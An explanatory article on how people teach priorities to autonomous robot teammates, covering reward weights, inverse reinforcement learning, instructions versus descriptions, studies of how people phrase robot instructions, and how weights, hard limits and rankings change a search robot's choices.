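# How people teach priorities to autonomous robot teammates through explanations

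## What a person can teach a robot teammate

A robot teammate chooses its own actions while sharing a task with a person. The person often knows things relevant to the task that the robot cannot sense, and some research on human-robot interaction studies how people pass on this knowledge during the task. People teach the robot by stating rules, approving or rejecting its proposals, giving reasons, and correcting its movements by voice or by hand.

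Suppose a robot and a firefighter are searching a damaged office building together. On the robot's map, the quickest way to the far stairwell is along a corridor. The firefighter has just come up from the storey below, where water is pouring through the ceiling, and thinks the corridor floor may collapse. The carpet looks sound from above, so the robot will take the corridor unless the firefighter tells it about the danger.

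Programmers cannot prepare the robot for every such case in advance. They could add a check for water damage, but the next building might have a gas leak, or a staircase that only the caretaker knows about. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers on value alignment, roughly the agreement between the priorities a machine acts on and those of the people it works with. It identifies the inability to foresee every situation as a recurring concern, and defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. Even a situation that everyone foresees can be hard to program for. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) raises the question of how anyone would write equations for safe driving, especially when an aggressive driver and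 a defensive one want different things from the same car.

Field trials give some idea of what the human partner adds. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports twelve half-hour searches of an obstacle course in Brisbane, using robots from a team that had tied for the top score in a major underground search contest. The robots found 90 of 96 hidden objects when an operator was free to step in, and 81 without one. Only two operators took part, both experts, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other crews. Their reasons for stepping in are more informative. They sent robots towards areas likely to hold many objects and steered them through spaces where the autonomy tended to fail.

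### Facts, rules, priorities and procedures

The firefighter could teach the robot facts, rules, priorities and procedures. A fact describes the world or the job: "The corridor floor may give way." A rule sets what the robot must, may or must not do in a given situation: "Do not enter a room until I have cleared it." A priority sets how much one goal matters relative to another when the team cannot fully meet both: "Finding people fast matters more than keeping yourself undamaged." A procedure is a series of steps: "Press on the floor with one leg, wait, and step forward only if it holds."

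A fact, a rule and a priority might all keep the robot out of the corridor in the morning, so an observer could not tell from that behavior which it had learned. If engineers prop up the floor at noon, a robot that learned the fact needs only one update to use the corridor again. A robot that learned a rule against using the corridor will keep taking the detour until someone withdraws the rule. A robot that learned a higher general priority on avoiding damage will have been too cautious all morning on sound floors elsewhere in the building.

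Facts also differ from priorities in where the robot can get them. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) separates uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about what the user intends. A robot can often reduce the first kind by moving and taking a new image, but no image shows which of several medicines a person wants. Asking has limits too, since an answer may help the robot choose among objects it has already seen but cannot bring an unseen one into view. The firefighter's warning concerns the world, but no camera angle on that storey would reveal it, so the robot has to get it from the person. *Learning to Assess Danger from Movies for Cooperative Escape Planning* (2022) describes a system for this kind of case, which combines human feedback about danger with the robot's own view and can use the result to find safer routes to an exit.

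### How a robot scores plans

To see what each lesson changes inside the robot, some vocabulary is necessary. A policy is the mapping from situations to actions that the robot follows. A feature is a measurable property of a plan, such as its duration or its distance from a person. A weight is the number that says how strongly a feature counts for or against a plan. The reward function is the formula that scores plans, and researchers usually write it as a sum of features times weights:

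R(plan) = w₁ × f₁(plan) + w₂ × f₂(plan) + … + wₙ × fₙ(plan)

Here each f is a feature and each w is its weight. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with two features. A person searches a series of sites for threats, and at each site a robot recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle, which is safer but slower. The reward is the negative of the weighted sum of health lost and time lost. The two weights add up to one, so a single number distinguishes a cautious person from a hurried one.

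A priority changes the weights. A fact keeps the weights the same but changes the feature values that the robot predicts, so the firefighter's warning raises the damage it expects from the corridor plan. A rule excludes plans regardless of their scores, and a procedure fills in part of the policy directly. None of this works if the robot lacks the relevant feature, because no weight can express a concern about floors in a formula that has no term for them. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) criticizes much earlier work for assuming that someone has listed the relevant features before the robot starts work, which is often unrealistic around people.

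### Inferring weights from behaviour

Teachers rarely think of their priorities as numerical weights. A firefighter, for example, cannot say how many scratched cameras are acceptable to save one minute. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by inferring the weights from what people do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high reward. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell treated in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is to find the reward function that observed behaviour optimises. Ng and Russell noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Setting every weight to zero always fits, because all plans are then equally good.

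People also make mistakes, so most methods do not require the observed behaviour to be perfect. They use the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person usually picks good plans, sometimes picks worse ones, and seldom picks terrible ones. In symbols,

P(plan) ∝ exp(R(plan))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The chance that the person chooses a plan grows exponentially with its reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the fuller form, which adds a number β for how reliably the person chooses well:

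P(plan) = exp(β × R(plan)) / sum of exp(β × R(p)) over every plan p the person could have chosen

When β is zero, the person chooses at random. When β is one, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a plan that is better by one unit of reward than the worse alternative, and about 20 times as likely if it is better by three units. As β grows, the person approaches always choosing the best plan. The robot uses this formula with Bayes' rule to infer the person's weights from their behavior. It starts with a probability for each candidate set of weights, multiplies each by the probability that a person with those weights would have behaved as this one did, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

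Jeon and colleagues apply this reasoning to several kinds of feedback. A demonstration is a choice among the paths the teacher could have shown. A push on a robot arm is a choice among possible pushes, and pressing the off switch is a choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue. A sentence such as "Do not go over the water" also counts as a choice, once someone has specified which paths fit which sentences.

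The noisily rational model has known faults. It descends from Luce's choice axiom, which psychologists devised for choices among a few distinct options, whereas paths through a building are numerous and often similar. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people online to pick a route round an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group of 37 saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there, and 41% went left. The noisily rational model predicted only 23%, because it counts each similar route as a new alternative. An amended model that treats similar routes almost as one option predicted 47.5%, which is consistent with 41% in so small a group. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that human motivation cannot be reduced entirely to preferences or any reward function.

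### What a detour leaves open

If the firefighter leads the robot to the stairwell the long way round and says nothing, the robot can't tell why. The corridor on the short route may be dangerous, the firefighter may always go the long way out of habit, or both routes may be fine and the firefighter just happened to turn left. If the reason was danger, the robot should stay out of the corridor later, even when it is alone and short of time. Otherwise it should take the short route.

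A single demonstration does not show a robot which priority the person has, because it is evidence for any priority that would explain the longer route. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who guides a robot arm in a curve around a laptop. The person may want the arm to avoid the laptop, stay near the human, or do both, or may prefer curved paths.

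More demonstrations help a robot recognise indifference, up to a point. A firefighter who does not care which route they take will probably take different routes on different trips. But Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that a person whose behaviour varies may care about a feature and have been too busy with other things to show it. They give each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. When β is close to zero, every possible weight on the feature makes the observed behaviour equally likely, so the demonstrations contain no information about the true weight.

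Habit is harder to detect because people repeat habitual detours as consistently as prudent ones. The noisily rational model treats errors as random, and *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that it therefore misses systematic departures from the best plan. Ten identical detours would make the robot increasingly confident of a preference the firefighter does not have. Repetition across tasks can also help the robot learn about the environment. *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019) starts from the observation that the way people do their tasks reflects what they know about their surroundings, and it combines a teacher's demonstrations and feedback from several tasks into one model of the environment. If the firefighter avoids the corridor on every errand, whatever the goal, the reason could plausibly be a fact about the corridor, but it could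 also be a habit of avoiding it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this difficulty. They split behaviour into a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The detour fits a firefighter who wants to stay off the floor and plans well, one who wants to fall through it and plans perversely, and one who wants nothing and walks a fixed route. Choosing the simplest account does not help, because the absurd ones are among the simplest. The proof places no limits on the planner, however, and Armstrong and Mindermann grant that existing methods can do well on many well-specified problems. Those methods succeed by adding an assumption about people, such as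 noisy rationality, that observation alone could not have supplied.

A person can quickly clarify their behaviour by saying the reason for it. If the listener can trust the speaker, "The floor is weak" rules out habit and indifference as explanations. But speech can be ambiguous too. In Hwang and colleagues' example, a person says only "Stay away", and the robot needs the demonstration to work out whether this refers to the laptop, the table or the human.

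### Two directions of explanation

An explanation is a message that gives a reason, and in a team, people and robots can each give explanations to the other. The firefighter's warning goes from a person to a robot. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) describes a case in the other direction, where a human searcher does not know which parts of a building may collapse. The robot has the structural data and proposes a way to split the search that lowers the human's risk.

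Most research on explainable robots studies the explanations robots give to people. Sobrín-Hidalgo's (2024) systematic review, *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, covers these explanations, as does much experimental work on household robots. For instance, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) recommends, based on a user study, that a home robot explain itself when an action is likely to surprise people, and that it mention the beliefs and intentions behind the action. Research on robots that learn from people has largely developed separately. Habibian and colleagues survey attempts to combine the two fields and conclude that people can teach better when the robot communicates what it has learned so far.

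In an example from *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), someone asks a service robot why it went the long way around the building, and it answers, "Because Fred told me to go that way last week." This answer is useful to a teacher because it shows that the robot is following a lesson, who gave the lesson, and that it may be out of date. According to the paper, however, plausibility may matter more than truth when an explanation is meant to give a good user experience. A plausible explanation might be enough to reassure a visitor, but a teacher needs the real cause to find and repair a mistaken lesson.

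### From the advice taker to language-model robots

People have wanted to improve machines by telling them things for nearly as long as artificial intelligence has existed. In *Programs with Common Sense*, printed in 1959, John McCarthy proposed the advice taker, a program that people would improve by "telling it about its symbolic environment and what is wanted from it". Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it used to judge positions, but McCarthy saw no existing scheme that could discover an abstract idea about the game. To learn one, he argued, a program "must first be capable of being told it". He expected people to instruct it mostly in declarative sentences, which describe a situation, with a few imperatives to say what they wanted. A machine can combine descriptions with what it has already stored, their order matters less than that of commands, and the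 instructor needs to know less about the machine's current state. In a progress report at MIT, McCarthy and Minsky described the programming language LISP as a tool for building the advice taker.

Interactive task learning has a similar aim. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) defines it as a machine learning a task from a human teacher, often piece by piece, and building a representation that people can interpret. The learner in *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (2016) learns words, spatial relations and procedures in conversation with an expert, and asks questions when it needs more information. Large language models have since made it workable to instruct machines in ordinary speech, instead of the formal logic McCarthy had planned on. Hwang and colleagues use one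 to work out which parts of a scene an instruction concerns, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses one to revise the robot's list of features after a spoken correction. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) studies single-sentence corrections to vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement. These networks typically have no list of features and weights that a teacher could read or change.

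## How people explain a task: instructions, descriptions and reasons

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which name an action, from descriptions, which state how much a feature is worth (its weight in the reward function). A firefighter who wants the robot to keep off a weak floor could give the instruction "Take the left-hand door" or the description "Wet floors are dangerous". The instruction tells the robot what to do at this junction but doesn't help at the next one. The description applies to every wet floor in the building, though it may leave the robot unsure which door to take.

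### How a helpful speaker chooses

Sumers and colleagues built their model around a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms. The value of each of the nine kinds of mushroom depends on its colour and texture. Green adds two points, blue takes away two, and red adds nothing. Spots add one point, stripes take away one, and a solid texture adds nothing. A tourist who knows none of this arrives at a patch of three mushrooms, hears one sentence from the guide and picks one mushroom. The tourist may then go on to other patches alone. The total number of picks is the horizon, H. A robot has a horizon of one if the firefighter directs it at every door, and a long horizon if it searches a whole floor by itself.

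The model starts with a tourist who takes words literally. After an instruction, this tourist takes the named mushroom if the patch has it and otherwise picks at random. After a description such as "green is worth +2", the tourist rules out every set of weights that contradicts it, and then favours the mushroom with the highest expected reward under the sets that remain. The guide anticipates this and works out what each possible sentence u would earn the tourist:

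Present(u) = sum, over the mushrooms m in this patch, of P(tourist picks m after hearing u) × R(m)

Future(u) = average of Present(u) over all the patches the tourist might visit

Value(u) = (1/H) × Present(u) + (1 − 1/H) × Future(u)

The guide then chooses a sentence according to the noisily rational model, with Value in place of reward:

P(guide says u) ∝ exp(β × Value(u))

When H is one, the future drops out of the calculation. As H grows, the patch in front of them matters less and less.

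Suppose the patch holds a spotted green mushroom worth 3, a striped green one worth 1 and a spotted blue one worth −1. "Take the spotted green one" earns the tourist 3 points here. "Green is worth +2" earns about 2, because the tourist cannot tell which green mushroom is better. In later patches, the instruction averages only 0.75 points per pick, because two patches in three have no spotted green mushroom and the tourist then picks at random. The description averages about 1.3, because about three patches in four have something green. Over two picks in total, the instruction still averages more, at 1.88 points per pick compared with 1.64. Over three picks they are almost level, and over ten the description averages 1.35 compared with 0.98 for the instruction.

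Sumers and colleagues simulated all 84 possible patches and found the same pattern, with instructions better at short horizons and descriptions at long ones. The advantage of instructions also depends on the number of options. Among three mushrooms, describing one well-chosen feature is often enough to identify the best. In a bigger patch, that description may leave several candidates, while an instruction still identifies one.

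### What a listener can infer

A listener who knows that the speaker is trying to help can learn more than the words literally state. If someone reports having eaten some of the cookies, we assume that a few are left, because a person who had eaten them all would have said so. In the same way, a tourist who hears "Take the spotted green one" can ask which weights would have led a helpful guide to say that, and conclude that green and spots are probably good. Sumers and colleagues call this a pragmatic listener. It applies Bayes' rule to the guide's choice of words:

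P(w | u) ∝ P(w) × sum, over each horizon H, of P(H) × P(guide says u | w, H)

Here w is a candidate set of weights. The formula sums over horizons because the listener does not know how far ahead the guide was thinking. The kind of sentence the guide uses is a clue to how far. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking only about this patch, so the listener should be careful about generalising from it.

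To see whether people behave like the model's guide, the researchers recruited 119 people online and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists, who would visit the visible patch and then zero, one or three unknown patches. Participants chose their advice from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. They favoured instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions otherwise, and 93 of the 99 used both.

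The researchers gave the resulting 2,772 sentences to several artificial listeners and measured how many points each would earn per pick in new patches. Perfect knowledge of the weights would earn 1.75. The literal listener earned 0.79 and the pragmatic one 0.94. The gain came from the instructions, where pragmatic inference added 0.42 points. On descriptions it lost 0.07, probably because the model is built on the assumption that guides exaggerate. Telling a tourist that spots are worth +2 can lead to better picks than giving the true value of +1, so the pragmatic listener discounts the stated number, even though the real guides almost always gave the true value.

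The advice also helped listeners that went on to learn from experience. Over 25 picks, a learner without advice fell 12.1 points short of the best possible total, and one that started from the pragmatic reading fell 9.6 short.

The guides could send only one sentence, and neither of the two kinds available covers "The floor is weak", which describes how the world will behave. Sumers and colleagues leave such descriptions to future work. In ordinary speech, people often attach a reason to an instruction: "Take the left-hand door, because the other floor is weak." This gives the robot an action for now and a fact it can use later. Speakers could then avoid choosing between helping the robot now and helping it later, though they would need a longer sentence. The mushroom study did not test this.

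### When teachers choose their own words

When teachers choose messages from a menu, instructions and descriptions are equally easy to send. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) instead let teachers type whatever they liked. They paired 208 people online. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot on a screen and collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. The teacher could see the values and sent chat messages afterwards.

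Teachers praised or criticised the learner's last move in 63% of rounds and described features in 34%, as in "The light-blue squares are high valued". Only 6% of rounds included an instruction, which told the learner what it should have done. A round could contain more than one type. Instructions were probably rare because a learner could collect 124 different combinations of objects in each round, and naming the best combination takes longer than naming a good colour. Teachers tended to describe features early on and to switch to praise as the learner improved.

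The researchers built artificial learners that treat all three types of message as evidence about weights. "Good job" counts in favour of the features of whatever the learner just collected. "Top left would have been better" counts in favour of the objects in that corner, and a description counts directly for or against the feature it names. Another 148 people then taught these learners live. A literal version averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score, and a neural network trained on the earlier conversations averaged 35.0%. A pragmatic version averaged 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score.

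The pragmatic version differed from the literal one by two simple assumptions. It treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and it lowered its estimate of every feature the teacher had not mentioned. The neural network mishandled negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data, though a firefighter's warnings would often take that form.

### Telling compared with showing

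Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, used a similar game to compare language with demonstration. Each object was worth +1 or −1 according to a rule about its colour, shape and fill. In the easiest version, one feature decided the value, so that blue objects were good and pink ones bad, for example. Harder rules combined several features. Some teachers sent chat messages, while others replayed the level as the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learners stated the value of each of the eight possible objects.

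Among the 208 pairs who finished, the odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with language as with demonstration, and the gap widened as the rules became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer rules that were too simple. For instance, someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is.

Language seemed to work because teachers could refer to an object's colour, shape or fill. In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were good but not these features, so they had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative". Their learners did much worse, and even with the easiest rule these pairs scored lower than the pairs who used demonstration. Demonstrators were largely unaffected because they could still collect the good objects. Robot teams can easily have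 the same problem. A firefighter may call a floor "spongy" when none of the robot's sensors measures sponginess, or the robot may detect a heat pattern that the firefighter cannot see and has no word for.

Demonstration also shifts work onto the learner. With the harder rules in this experiment, teachers who demonstrated found the game easy, but their learners found it hard. When teachers used language, they and their learners agreed on how hard the game was, and that difficulty depended on whether the teacher could see the features.

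These results concern rules about categories and may not hold for physical procedures. According to *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, adding speech to gesture improved neither people's flint-knapping nor their satisfaction with the teaching. A firefighter showing the robot how hard to press on a floor might likewise gain little from talking.

### How people phrase instructions for robots

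Two studies at Carnegie Mellon University examined how clearly untrained people refer to objects. *Spatial references and perspective in natural language instructions for collaborative manipulation* (Li, Scalise and colleagues, 2016) first reported them, and *Human-Centered Design of Robot Explanations* (Scalise, 2017) gives a fuller account. Online participants saw a picture of 15 coloured blocks on a table, with an arrow pointing to one, and wrote an instruction telling a partner across the table to pick up that block. Everyone saw the same grey silhouette as the partner, but half read that it was a robot and half that it was a person.

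People wrote instructions of about the same length to the robot and the person, averaging between 14 and 15 words. They used "please" in 3.2% of instructions to the robot and 6.1% of those to the person. They took the listener's point of view, as in "the block on your left", in 20.6% of instructions to the robot and 28.1% of those to the person. This is a problem for robots, because people adapted less to the listener they had less experience with.

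Of the 1,400 instructions, 32% depended on a point of view that the writer never stated, such as "the block that is on far right". More than a third could have meant more than one block. The researchers then asked 356 new participants to click on the block each instruction meant:

| Wording of the instruction | Correct block | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No left or right needed ("closest to you") | 80% | 11.4 s |
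| Partner's side stated ("on your left") | 66% | 16.9 s |
| Side not stated ("on far right") | 62% | 17.8 s |

Saying whose left was meant helped so little that the difference could be chance. Avoiding "left" and "right" altogether worked better. The listeners were people, so these figures show how hard the sentences were for competent speakers, and a robot could do worse.

People may also choose instructions that are useful only once. Marge and Rudnicky's *Comparing Spoken Language Route Instructions for Robots across Environment Representations* found that people who gave robots close-range directions generally preferred to state distances. An instruction such as "Go forward three metres" works from only one spot and gives no reason for the robot to go there.

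People leave more out of their requests as tasks get longer. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 students with no robotics experience videos of a robot doing 15 household tasks, and asked how they would request the same thing from another person. The average request grew from 9.1 words for one-step tasks to only 15.8 words for tasks with three or more steps. The share of actions, objects and destinations that people specified directly fell from 89% for one-step tasks to 27% for the longest tasks, leaving the listener to work out the rest from the scene or from common sense.

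People can usually fill in what a request leaves out, but current robot models struggle with some of these gaps. Xu and Wu tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on 120 simulated tasks. It succeeded 38.0% of the time when the request spelled out each action, object and destination. Success fell to 33.5% when the request stated only the desired result, and to 22.8% when it stated only a wish, such as "I want the objects sorted by color". People often express priorities as wishes, so this is a serious weakness in a robot meant to learn those priorities.

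People also often leave out how much they want something to change. *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026) classified references in spoken and gestured commands for moving objects. Only 24.3% were fully explicit, and 25.8% left the size of the change open, as in "move it closer to the front". Similarly, "be more careful" tells a robot to give caution more weight, but not how much more.

### Talking to several robots

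With several robots in a room, the person also has to decide who should do what, or let the robots decide. To study this, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Language Environment*, had people play the robots in virtual reality. The 52 participants were split into 13 groups of four, each with one person playing a human and three playing household robots. Each group cleaned an apartment together, talking to coordinate the work.

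Many participants said afterwards that they would rather assign the tasks themselves. During the sessions, however, the robots led an average of 5.3 conversations about coordination and the human led 4.2. All five groups in which robots led most of the coordination finished cleaning, compared with one of the three in which the human led most of it.

The robots may have led because the people playing them knew more about the job. They had a to-do list, a map and labels on the objects, none of which the human had. The study also had only thirteen groups, so it doesn't show that robots should lead. The interviews are more useful for understanding teaching. One participant did not mind who handled the details "as long as I make the final decision", and another wanted suggestions from the robot but no decisions. People seemed happy to leave the steps to the robots if they could still set the priorities.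 Most began by taking full control and handed over more as the robots completed tasks. In the mushroom model, this corresponds to a lengthening horizon, which should make descriptions more valuable over time.

Robots in a shared room can hear speech that isn't meant for them. One participant worried that robots might mistake a conversation for a command. A firefighter who tells one robot to ignore a closed door may not want the other two to treat the instruction as a general rule.

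### Hurried, vague and mistaken teachers

A pragmatic listener assumes that the speaker is helpful, knows the truth and chooses words carefully. The guides in the mushroom study came close to this, partly by design. They had passed a quiz on the value of every feature and could look the values up at any time. In attention checks, they were told which feature to describe, and those who repeatedly gave it a false value were excluded. The finding that guides tell the truth therefore comes from people who had already been screened for truthfulness.

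Ordinary teachers vary much more in how clearly they explain. MacMahon (2007) found that people following other people's route instructions reached and identified the destination in about two-thirds of trials. In *Toward Understanding Natural Language Directions*, 15 people each wrote ten sets of directions for others to try. All of the best writer's directions could be followed, but only 30% of the worst writer's. A robot should therefore keep track of who has been clear before, rather than trust every teacher equally.

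When people are in a hurry, it is harder to interpret what they leave unsaid. The pragmatic learner in the chat game did well partly because it treated unmentioned features as unimportant, but its teachers had unlimited time to write. Even without a deadline, people leave things out. In an earlier experiment of this kind, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers pointed out the most valuable objects at once but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. A firefighter who shouts "Watch the stairs!" without mentioning a gas leak has not judged the leak to be unimportant. None of these experiments measured teaching under time pressure, so they don't show how much less importance a robot should give to features that a hurried person doesn't mention.

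A mistaken description can permanently mislead the literal listener, which gives zero probability to any weights that contradict what it heard. Because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, no later evidence can raise them above zero. The pragmatic listener keeps some probability on other values because it allows for a speaker who exaggerates or chooses badly. It did slightly worse with the truthful guides as a result, but that would be a small loss in exchange for being able to recover when a firefighter misreads a gauge.

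Bad demonstrations may hinder learning more than bad explanations do. In simulations with artificial teachers and learners, *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found that teaching through language was less affected than teaching by demonstration when the teacher was less competent. Learners who saw only a few demonstrations from such teachers failed to learn. It is unclear whether this holds for people teaching robots, because the artificial agents invented their own language.

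A robot can also misjudge whether a person is teaching. In *Showing versus Doing*, first published in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked some people to do a task on a grid of coloured tiles and others to show someone how to do it. Those showing the task retraced their steps 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those just doing it, and visited a greater variety of tiles. The extra steps weren't needed to complete the task, but they gave an observer more information about how to do it.

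Sumers and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that it is safest to assume people are not trying to teach. Their own results show that this assumption can lower a listener's score. A listener that assumed every guide was thinking only of the present patch earned 0.83 points per pick in new patches, compared with 0.91 for one that always assumed a horizon of four and 0.94 for one that inferred the horizon from each sentence. All the guides in that study were trying to help, though. If a firefighter is simply getting on with the search, a robot that assumes it is being taught could read a purpose into every habitual detour.

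## How a taught priority changes the robot's choice

Suppose the robot has understood the firefighter correctly and must now choose between two plans for searching the next floor. Plan A checks more places where victims are likely to be, while plan B is quicker and safer. The risk column scores how dangerous each route is.

| | Likely victims checked | Minutes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 | 10 | 3 |
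| Plan B | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The robot starts with weights of 10 per victim, −1 per minute and −1 per unit of risk. Its reward function gives:

A: (10 × 2) − 10 − 3 = 7

B: (10 × 1) − 4 − 1 = 5

The robot chooses A. The firefighter then tells it that safety matters more than it assumed, and the robot changes the risk weight to −3. A now scores 20 − 10 − 9 = 1 and B scores 10 − 4 − 3 = 3, so the robot chooses B.

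The robot stops preferring plan A once the risk weight drops below −2, where both plans score 4. At −1.5, plan A would still lead by 5.5 to 4.5, so the robot can learn a lesson without changing its choice. A firefighter who sees it choose plan A anyway may repeat the lesson and push the weight further than they meant to.

Only the ratios between the weights affect the choice, so doubling all three would not change it. With the original weights, the robot would accept up to ten extra units of risk to check one more victim in the same time. With a risk weight of −3, it would accept just over three.

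Changing the other weights can also make the robot switch to B. If the risk weight stays at −1, the robot chooses B when each minute subtracts more than about 1.33 points, or when a victim is worth less than 8. Someone who sees the robot switch to B can't tell whether it now gives more weight to risk, more weight to time or less weight to victims.

### The same flip from a fact

The firefighter could instead tell the robot that the ceiling along A's route is cracked. The robot keeps its original weights but raises A's risk from 3 to 6. A now scores 20 − 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot chooses B, which scores 5.

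The team then moves to another building with the same two options. The ceiling there is sound, so A's risk is 3 again.

| What the robot learned | Choice in the first building | Choice in the second building |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A (7 to 5) | A (7 to 5) |
| The fact: A's risk is 6 here | B (5 to 4) | A (7 to 5) |
| The priority: risk weight is −3 | B (3 to 1) | B (3 to 1) |

As with the corridor floor, if the firefighter meant only a fact but the robot learned a priority, the robot is too cautious elsewhere, and here it leaves a likely victim unchecked. If the firefighter wants more caution everywhere but the robot learned only the fact, it will take a risk in the second building that the firefighter would reject.

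A robot could also make both changes after a single warning and so count the danger twice. In the first building, A would then score 20 − 10 − 18 = −8. The robot would choose A only if it checked at least four likely victims, rather than the three needed with the fact alone.

### Weights, limits and rankings

The robot could store the firefighter's priority on safety as a weight, a hard limit or a strict (lexicographic) ranking. The weight is the −3 used above. The hard limit excludes any plan with a risk above 2, and the robot scores the remaining plans with its original weights. The ranking puts low risk first, victims second and time third. A lower goal matters only when plans tie on every higher goal.

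All three make the robot choose B over A, but they can lead to different choices when the options change. The table assumes the robot has to carry out one of the plans.

| Available plans | Risk weight of −3 | Risk at most 2 | Risk ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | B |
| A, B and plan C, which checks 6 victims in 10 minutes at risk 15 | C | B | B |
| A and B, after a tremor adds 1.5 to the risk of each | B | No permitted plan | B |
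| A, B and plan D, which checks nobody in 4 minutes at risk 0.9 | B | B | D |

When a robot uses weights to compare routes, enough victims can justify any risk. The firefighter may have had ordinary routes in mind when asking for more caution, and might never send anyone along a route with a risk of 15. Weights chosen by experts can have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. Nine gave enough detail to compare a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher.

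The same review found that at least 13 of 19 publications rewarded driving habits as well as outcomes. For example, one reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A firefighter could cause a similar problem by telling the robot to keep to the left-hand wall. If the robot stores this as a weight, it loses points for stepping around a hole.

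A teacher can check for such faults by comparing a safe default with a gamble. The robot is indifferent between them when

score(default) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(failure)

where p is the chance of success. Suppose waiting outside scores 0, a successful search scores 10 and a search that ends in a collapse scores −40. Then p is 0.8, and the robot prefers to go in whenever the chance of a collapse is below 20%. A firefighter who could never choose a weight may know at once that 20% is far too high. When *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applied this test, none of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drivers, though one of the nine was for a racing video game.

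A car that learns by trial and error can learn not to move at all if the penalty for crashing is large. The review suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

A hard limit avoids the problem with plan C because the robot may not exceed it for any number of victims. But it can leave the robot with no permitted plan, as happens after the tremor. Plan B then exceeds the limit by 0.5 and plan A by 2.5, but both are equally unacceptable under it. If the robot were allowed to wait outside, it would have a permitted plan, but it would not check anyone.

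Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, compared two ways to make a robot avoid an area, a penalty and something closer to a hard limit. A person tells the robot to avoid an area that its mapping system treats as free floor, such as an expensive rug, and a model that matches words to images locates it. In one version, the planner heavily penalized entering the area. In simulation, this robot collided in a home gym and drove over the rug in a hallway. Another version added a filter that overrides the planner when the robot is about to reach a state from which it could no longer avoid the area. This robot followed the instruction in both places.

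In a real-world test with an area marked off with caution tape, a robot using the filter took 26.2 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 17.6 seconds for one that ignored the tape and cut through. Unlike the planner, the filter also allowed for disturbances in the robot's motion, which may explain some of its advantage over the penalty.

A strict ranking always leaves the robot with a choice, but tiny differences in the top goal can determine that choice. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the underlying assumption that even an infinitesimal gain on the first goal is better than a large gain on the second. If minimizing risk ranked first, the robot would hardly ever consider victims, because measured risks are rarely exactly equal. If it could wait outside at no risk, it would never go in. If victims ranked first, the robot would accept any risk to check one more person.

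Slack makes a ranking less extreme by letting the robot give up a little of the top goal. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of someone willing to arrive up to 20% later than the fastest time. With a slack of 0.5 on risk, the robot would consider every plan whose risk is within 0.5 of the safest plan's. Plan D has a risk of 0.9, so B would stay in consideration and win because it checks a victim. Someone still has to choose the slack, and a plan just outside it loses no matter how many victims it would check.

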